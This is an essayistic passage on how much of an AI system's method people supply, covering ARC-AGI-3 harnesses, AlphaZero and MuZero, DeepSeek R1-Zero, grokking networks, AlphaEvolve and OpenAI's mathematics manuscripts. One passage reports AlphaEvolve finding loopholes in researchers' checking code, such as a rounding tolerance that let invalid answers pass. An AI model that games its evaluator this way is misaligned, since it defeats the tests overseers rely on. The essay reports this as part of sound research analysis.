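The two setups used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and steps during a task, and it can contain a great deal of human thought. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the "Human Intelligence Harness", which the foundation deliberately built as an example with as much human intelligence in it as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games, but that score should not be credited to a model.

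Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme harness. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that help of this kind doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because neither game is among the three that the foundation says researchers were building for, so the harness may have carried over to one new game and not to the other.

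Neither harness that the foundation used for Astra contains strategies for the games. The *Standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve the game, but its reasoning doesn't carry over from one move to the next, so it has to rely on notes and decide what to write in them. Astra's notes were very compact. One entry recorded that the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

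The *Provider Adapter* harness lets a model use the memory features that its developer designed. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. The model had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but its explanation is plausible, and the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

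The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He ruled out harnesses that people had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that anyone using the model could turn on, as long as the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* was more critical, arguing that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI was selling a model. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one. TNW also pointed out that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

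A distinction in Chollet's 2019 paper may settle part of this. He wanted to subtract built-in knowledge about the world or the task, but not built-in ways of turning experience into knowledge, because he thought those are intelligence. Keeping reasoning from one move to the next seems to belong with the ways of learning. It gives Astra no information about which block to push, and nobody would deduct points from a human player for having a memory. OpenAI's engineers designed the memory features, but they also designed the training that produced the model, so the fact that they designed something is no reason to subtract it. The Human Intelligence Harness is different because people built knowledge about the games into it.

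So 99.9% is a fair score for Astra with its memory, but not for Astra in every software setup. The 62.7% still shows a weakness, because a player with a notebook could in principle write down everything she needs, and Astra often didn't, though it could choose its notes. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions too.

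In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But of these tools, people supplied only the means of running programs. Astra wrote the programs themselves after it encountered the game, so in Chollet's terms they are skill it acquired.

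### What the subtraction leaves unsettled

Nobody can carry out Chollet's subtraction exactly. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on shortest programs that no general procedure can find, and nobody can list everything a language model has learned before it starts a game. Its training text presumably includes many descriptions of video games. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't subtract any of this knowledge. It counts actions, which are a form of experience, and relies on new games to make prior knowledge less useful. In 2019, Chollet wrote that a test based on core knowledge should not be used for systems with more extensive priors. Taken strictly, that would exclude every language model. Astra's score measures how quickly it learned new games using everything it already knew, which is impressive but isn't the quantity in Chollet's formula.

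Measuring knowledge by the length of programs also implies that a system that knows the rules of chess already has nearly everything it needs for perfect play. A short program can play perfectly if it contains the rules and an instruction to try every possible continuation, although it would never finish choosing its first move. Turing criticised a similar assumption, that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences. Chollet discussed efficiency in computing and time separately. In practice, Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 private games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

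People are also born with priors. If we subtract what engineers gave a machine, we should also subtract what evolution gave us, and Chollet's formula does this in principle. He thought people would still do well, because they can handle situations that none of their ancestors faced. But he admitted that psychologists don't know exactly which knowledge is innate, so it's uncertain how much to subtract. The testers had also learned a lot since birth. For example, one of the public games gives the player three lives, which is easier to understand if you have played a video game before.

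Developers may also have trained for the format. The best score in the Standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, which could reflect broad improvement or practice on thousands of similar games. The foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, which should keep memorised solutions from working, but a model could still benefit from general practice at exploring small grid games. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The foundation accepted that Astra had met the threshold but did not claim that it was a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

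Even if we could subtract built-in knowledge perfectly, we would be assuming that it doesn't count as intelligence. Suppose an experienced doctor recognises a rare disease at once, and a gifted student with no medical knowledge learns to recognise it in a week. If we start measuring at the start of that week, the student acquires a skill and the doctor mostly uses what she already knew. We would ordinarily call both of them intelligent. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

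Chollet wanted a measure that would direct research towards machines that can adapt, and didn't claim that it was the one true definition of intelligence. For his purpose, it makes sense to leave out what the machines already knew. But a low score then can't show that solving the problem took no intelligence. In the maze example, the system with the hand-written rules scores low because it had little left to learn, but it may still have had to plan a difficult route through each level.

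## How much of the method people supply to systems that learn

Developers can leave out part of what they built into a machine, retrain the machine and see whether it still works, though nobody can remove exactly what they contributed. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, did this several times with Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves.

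Chess programs had long scored positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand. People had no good formula to supply for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found heuristics that worked.

### From human games to none

People still gave the first of these programs, AlphaGo, a lot of help. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a neural network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games that people had played online. It picked the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a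 given position.

The programmers also wrote the procedure that used these networks, *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program explores many imaginary continuations of the game. At each step it favours moves that the first network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves it has seldom tried. It scores the position it reaches and updates the average score of every move that led there. It then plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

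*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that, unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, learned without records of human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Its tree search usually found better moves than its neural network suggested. The network learned to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, which improved later searches. The program then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

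AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. This is hard to explain if AlphaGo Zero's skill only reflected what human players knew.

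AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate copy for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report three matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
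| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move and couldn't save time for difficult positions, so the margin of victory may overstate AlphaZero's advantage. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, and nobody had told AlphaZero which positions were worth examining. By Newell and Simon's standard of choosing wisely where to look, this selectivity is more impressive than the score.

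AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet proposed, AlphaZero's training showed much less intelligence than its play suggests.

AlphaZero still looked ahead using rules that people had programmed. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which had to learn to look ahead without them. From the present position and a possible move, its network predicts any points the move will earn, which moves will then be good, and how the game will turn out. It can repeat this for several moves in a row. Its internal states need not resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched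 AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and outscored the previous best system on 42 of them.

The researchers say that MuZero didn't need any knowledge of the rules, which is a slight exaggeration. At each real turn, the software supplied the legal moves. The researchers also gave it the last 100 positions in chess, instead of the eight it got in Go, so that it could predict draws correctly. They presumably chose 100 because chess players can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, in which case a rule that MuZero wasn't given still influenced its design.

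### What was still built in

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that neither system started blank. He treated a system's cognition as depending on its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing things, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A truly blank slate would start with only a minimal learning procedure, and no built-in knowledge or ways of representing things.

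Marcus listed what the programmers had supplied instead. The largest item was the tree search. The networks also had *convolutional* layers, which apply the same pattern detectors all over the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. AlphaGo Zero had a procedure that made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. DeepMind left this out of AlphaZero, and Marcus noted that it would presumably have harmed AlphaZero's chess, since pawns move in only one direction. The programmers also built in the board and the rules. Marcus added that people choose the number of layers, the learning rule and the learning rate for practically every neural network, though they seldom describe these choices as innate knowledge.

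Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the program scored 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which scored 3,144. Before AlphaGo, Go programs that used tree search had reached only strong amateur level. So the search also needed something that could judge a position, which people had never managed to write.

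The two contributions are also hard to separate, because AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the results of the search. The search the programmers wrote resembles a chess teacher's advice to consider the opponent's replies and spend most time on the promising ones. The advice is good for many games, but a pupil who follows it still has to work out which replies are promising.

Marcus expected that a system able to play both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems had. MuZero later played both, keeping the tree search and convolutional layers but using less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, so he seems to have overestimated how much knowledge of the rules had to be built in. His point about tree search still stands, since nobody had shown that MuZero could invent it. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried its earlier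 Atari system on Go, failed, and not reported it. He had no evidence for this, but the general worry is fair, because researchers who try many designs and keep the one that works add some of their knowledge of the problem through that choice, even when the finished program contains no explicit advice.

### Rewarding answers instead of reasoning

A program can generate all its own experience in a game, but a language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, so removing the human contribution is harder. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an attempt to remove one part of it, the worked solutions that developers had often used to teach models to reason. DeepSeek took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions at this stage. The company called the result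 R1-Zero.

The model attempted each problem sixteen times. Software rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The training formula then compared each attempt with the other fifteen:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. The advantages depend only on the final answers, not on whether individual steps were sensible.

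On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and went back over its steps.

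Besides the score, people supplied the problems and a prompt that told the model to reason before answering, without specifying how. DeepSeek attributed the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation, but its researchers doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 training steps, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

The more important objection is that the model had already learned to reason from human text. People who write out solutions often stop, notice a mistake and start again. Those who regard language models as cultural technologies would say R1-Zero was drawing on such writing. The training formula gives this objection some support. If all sixteen answers are wrong, none scores better than the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. A model that scored 15.6% on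 the competition before this training clearly had some useful habits to strengthen.

Several research groups tested the objection in 2025. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's original model already produced remarks like R1-Zero's "wait" before the training with rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues gave other models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models trained with rewards did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on that problem to 70% without enabling it to solve anything new.

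A count of successes over hundreds of attempts includes lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The result also may not hold for all training of this kind. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer, on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

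Even if Yue and his colleagues are right about most models, the training isn't trivial, because learning which of one's habits to try first is a gain in intelligence by Newell and Simon's standard. Their objection is stronger on the question of who supplied the method. R1-Zero's designers didn't write its ways of checking its work, but these ways probably didn't come from the rewards alone either, because the model had already been trained on many examples of them.

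DeepSeek later put some human guidance back for the benefit of readers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced the model's performance.

### Adding by turning round a circle

A much smaller network gives a clearer case, because it wasn't trained on any text. It learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For 70 + 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The researchers gave the network example sums with their answers. It first memorised these, and only later could it answer sums that weren't among them.

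Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the trained network's internals to find out how it did this. It had learned to convert numbers into rotations. One step on the clock is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 70 corresponds to a turn of 223.0 degrees and 60 to a turn of 191.2 degrees. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is one full circle plus 54.2 degrees, and 54.2 degrees is 17 steps.

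The network has no protractor, so it represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If A and B are the two angles, it combines them with identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then tests every possible answer by turning the hand back through the corresponding angle, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes. The right answer brings the hand back to the top, where the cosine is 1. A single clock wouldn't be very reliable, because an answer of 18 would leave the hand only 3.19 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.998. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds, which *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls key frequencies. On a clock that turns thirty times as fast, the answer 18 is about 96 degrees out,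 and its cosine is −0.10. When the network adds up the scores, 17 has the highest total by a wide margin.

Nobody programmed this method into the network or gave it examples of the method in use. Mathematicians had long known the identities, but the researchers had to work out after training that the network was using them. Other researchers found that such networks can also learn a different method, which they named "pizza", and that one network can use several methods at once. We would not expect this variety if people had specified the method when they set up the task.

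This shows that a network can arrive at a procedure its designers didn't have in mind, but it doesn't show much intelligence, because the network can do only one kind of sum. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the network's mathematics elegant but specific to that task. Someone who thinks language models contain a huge collection of narrow tricks could regard the procedure as one such trick, though a very good one.

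Large language models have also learned unexpected ways to add. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the size of the answer. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

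The technique reveals only part of what happens inside such a model, so Claude may also have used other routes. Still, the result matters for the objection about human text. Claude's training text must have contained the school method many times, and Claude could describe it perfectly well, but its answer came from something else. So finding a method in the training text doesn't establish that the model uses it. (Parallel routes also appear in small networks. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez on networks that added long numbers by handling the digits in separate streams.)

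### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In all these cases, people wrote the *learning rule*, which determines how a system changes with experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that researchers had found such rules by hand over many years, and describes an attempt to automate this work. Later, in 2025, researchers at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had found a better rule than the ones people had designed.

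Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had many artificial players learn a range of games using a shared rule, which their procedure kept changing so that the players would score higher. The rule determined what the players predicted and how they learned from their predictions. The researchers had not decided what every prediction should mean. They later found that some predictions anticipated large rewards, while others anticipated how varied the player's own future choices would be.

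The rule outperformed the hand-designed ones on the Atari games. That comparison slightly favors the rule, because the procedure had used those same games to find it, although people had also spent years improving their own rules on Atari. Results on games the search hadn't used are better evidence. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algotithms* (2026), reports that the rule also worked well on such games, including NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game. Using a wider range of games in the search produced an even stronger rule.

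People still wrote the procedure for improving the rule, chose the games, and defined improvement by the games' scores.

### Did people specify the method?

The claim that people specified the method is truer of some systems than of others. It is false of the network that adds by rotation, because people specified only how it would learn. It is partly true of AlphaZero, because people wrote the tree search but not the judgement that guided it. R1-Zero's designers didn't write its ways of reasoning, but other people had probably supplied many examples of them. For the machine-discovered rule, people specified only how to search for a way of learning, not how the players would learn or play.

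Defenders of the designer view can always trace a learned method back to something people designed, but their claim gets weaker with each step back. AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go, so that procedure can't account for the differences between how it plays chess and how it plays Go. Those differences must have come from the rules people supplied for each game and from the games AlphaZero played against itself. Like Turing's teacher, the designers can claim credit for a very good method of teaching, but not for what AlphaZero discovered through it.

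People's choices still matter when they supply a way to learn rather than a way to solve the problem. Engineers choose the architecture, and the data for language models contains a huge amount of human knowledge. A poor choice of architecture or data can prevent a system from learning anything useful. In these experiments, people gave up the scoring least of all. In every case they provided a definite test, such as winning a game or getting the right remainder, that a computer could apply millions of times without asking anyone to judge the result.

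## Who chooses the problem when machines do research

People decided that Go, school mathematics or addition was worth learning before any of these systems started to learn it. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. They thought a solution might take only mathematical or experimental skill, while raising a new question takes imagination. If they were right, a machine that solves the problems people give it does the part of research that requires less intelligence.

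It's easy to invent a question that nobody has answered, such as whether the number of sevens in the first 10⁴⁰ digits of pi is odd or even, but nobody has any reason to answer that one. A good research problem has to be within reach and lead to something else, and researchers have no test that identifies such problems in advance. They therefore have to choose from an enormous number of candidates with little to guide them. Newell and Simon thought intelligence consists in making such choices wisely, so on their account finding a good problem should take a good deal of intelligence.

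Finding a problem isn't always harder than solving it. Pierre de Fermat wrote his last theorem in the margin of a book in about 1637, and mathematicians didn't prove it until the 1990s.

### Thirty-one art students

In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe how people find problems. They gave 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago a table with about two dozen objects. Each student chose some, arranged them on another table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them, and how much he changed the drawing as he worked.

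The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that some students treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time finding and formulating a visual problem. According to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting*, some students were still rearranging objects after 50 minutes and finished the drawing in a panic.

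The researchers then hung the drawings without the artists' names, and five professors rated them. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that the students who had spent their time formulating the problem got much higher ratings for creativity. Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the 31, by Boing Boing's account. Eight of the 11 who had ranked lowest at problem-finding had given up art, and the top-ranked were still painting. (HKU says that the researchers traced all 31.)

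This is suggestive, but the numbers are small. About half of the group gave up art, so we would expect five or six of any 11 students to have done so, and the difference comes down to two or three people. Caring more about art might also have led some students both to take longer over a drawing and to stay in the profession. And the study measured creativity in work whose success can be judged only by other people's opinions, so we can't use it to determine how much problem-finding matters in mathematics.

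The researchers had also chosen the assignment, and the students found their problems within it. Being given an assignment therefore doesn't rule out problem-finding, as long as the assignment leaves enough open.

### Simon's reply

Simon thought that finding problems was itself a form of problem-solving. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he said he could state his thesis by changing the "as" in the title to "is". Mind Hacks' *The scientist as problem solver* (2015) quotes his conclusion that scientific discovery would then need no separate theory.

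Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, arguing that when an artist discovers a problem, the problem, the method and the solution are all unknown at the start. Simon's programs were given much more. BACON, for instance, received a table that already contained the two relevant columns.

Simon could answer with KEKADA, a later program he wrote with Deepak Kulkarni. It simulated the work of Hans Krebs, who discovered how the liver makes urea. The program predicted the result of each experiment and chose its next problem by a heuristic, "follow up surprises". For example, when a substance called ornithine produced far more urea than predicted, the program's next problem was to explain why.

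Douglas Lenat's program AM had gone further in the 1970s, because it had no particular question to answer. It started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for making new ones and judging how interesting they were. One heuristic favoured concepts with some examples but not many. AM examined numbers with very few divisors, arrived at the primes, and proposed that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. Eventually it ran out of interesting tasks. Lenat later accepted that part of its success came from its programming language, in which small changes to a program often produced meaningful mathematics.

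So a program that follows rules can find problems, and Simon was right that this needs no special faculty. But Lenat had written AM's standards of interest himself, much as the users of GPS wrote its table of differences. Simon's thesis also doesn't imply that a good problem solver will be good at finding problems, even if both tasks use search; a strong chess player, for example, may have no talent for inventing games.

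### People write the test

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on unsolved problems associated with Erdős. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, has a model make up its own practice tasks. People's part in choosing and checking varied between them:

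| | Who chose the problem | What counted as success | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Researchers | A high score from a program that people wrote | The same program |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A mathematician, from an existing list | A proof or disproof of the stated conjecture | Proof-checking software |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI's staff, at least for the most part | A full solution | Software for some; mathematicians are still checking others |
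| Absolute Zero | The model | Rules that people wrote | A computer that ran the code |

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve resembles Ashby's mechanical chess player, except that a language model's suggestions are much better than random ones.

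*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of which the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

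Writing the evaluator takes some care. When Gómez-Serrano, Tao and two colleagues used AlphaEvolve on more problems, it was good at finding loopholes in their checking code, such as a tolerance for rounding errors that let an invalid answer pass. AlphaEvolve had only the score to guide it, so it couldn't tell when the score stopped measuring what the researchers wanted. They had to notice this themselves and rewrite the test.

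### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, catalogues on a website. Bloom selected 68 of the 652 that were still open, for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). People had therefore chosen these problems twice, first when Erdős posed them and again when Bloom selected them.

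A schoolchild can understand the question in Problem 1, but someone had to see that it was worth asking. No two selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest of n such numbers can be, and he conjectured that it can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Astra took about 15 hours on one solution and 16 on the other.

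With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three more problems, including Problem 1, where it disproved Erdős's conjecture. All attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The results were quite consistent, since Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four attempts at it, but never solved most of the rest.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI proof about an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

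### Who chose the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain who chose the problems behind the company's 722 manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the repository describes an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing the *New York Times*, adds that OpenAI's team compiled new test sets of unsolved problems once its models could do the older ones. So people seem to have supplied the problems, or at least the lists of them.

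Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suggested to *Scientific American* that OpenAI's model was posing problems itself. They said certain questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that probably nobody at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

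Even if they are right, we would need to know more before crediting the model with skill at choosing problems. A system could generate thousands of questions, most of them dull, and people could publish the ones that turned out well. The 372 families come to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI has not released the failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) is otherwise enthusiastic about the results, but it similarly cautions that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

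The people who posed the problems apparently gave little help with solving them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat this as unverified until others can use the model. One line of the prompt, which thezvi quotes, told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Even that line tells the solver that somebody thinks a solution is within reach, which a researcher choosing her own problem has to judge for herself.

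### What anyone has checked

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems came with formal proofs at the time of the release. Formal proofs later covered about 42% of the main results. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not whether that is the statement mathematicians cared about or whether somebody had already proved it.

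Human readers have to check the results that lack formal proofs, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

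Machines do some of this checking too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, OSVerify found a fatal error in a proof that three AI reviews had passed. A favourable report from an AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct.

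Before the October release, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of open problems as tests. According to Hindustan Times, they worried that this could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Mathematicians often choose a problem because they expect to learn something from the attempt, while a company testing its model chooses one to find out how good the model is. But a solution can still be useful to people who didn't choose the problem. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the families for new constructions and proof methods that others might reuse, without certifying that the proofs were correct.

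### Tasks that a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had one language model choose its own practice problems, proposing small programming tasks and then solving them. In each task, the model had to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples. A computer ran the code to check the answers.

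The model earned the most reward for proposing tasks that it could solve, but only rarely. If it solved a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task was 1 − s, except that a task it never solved earned nothing. With eight attempts, a task it solved once earned 0.875, one it solved seven times earned 0.125, and one it solved every time earned 0.

The model became better at programming without using practice problems written by people, and it also improved at mathematics, which it hadn't practised. So it could choose tasks that were good for its own training. But it had already learned from human text, as R1-Zero had, and people had fixed the kinds of task and the formula. The formula gives no credit to a task for being interesting or for leading to other questions.

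### When only the question comes from people

A researcher with a good question still has to decide which experiments would answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

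Two cases can't show much about what agents can do, and authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Newer models might also do better. But the cases separate two abilities that benchmarks usually combine. The agents could carry out experiments but could not produce research that the people who had asked the question would accept.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". This describes how the company divides the work, but it doesn't show whether a model could set the priorities well, because a company has good reasons to keep that decision for itself, such as controlling where its money goes.

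It can be hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. In the same month, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people had already picked out the system as worth studying, and Claude did not start from nothing. But a colleague who hears about four years of findings and sees what they add up to has still done something clever. Turing's condition about teachers applies here. If the group had communicated the discovery itself, the discovery belongs to the group, but if it had communicated only some of the evidence, Claude may have supplied the rest. To decide, we would need a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added.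 (There is a similar dispute about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Infobae reports that two mathematicians accused the company of using their data and ideas, and that OpenAI denied it.)

### Grading autonomy

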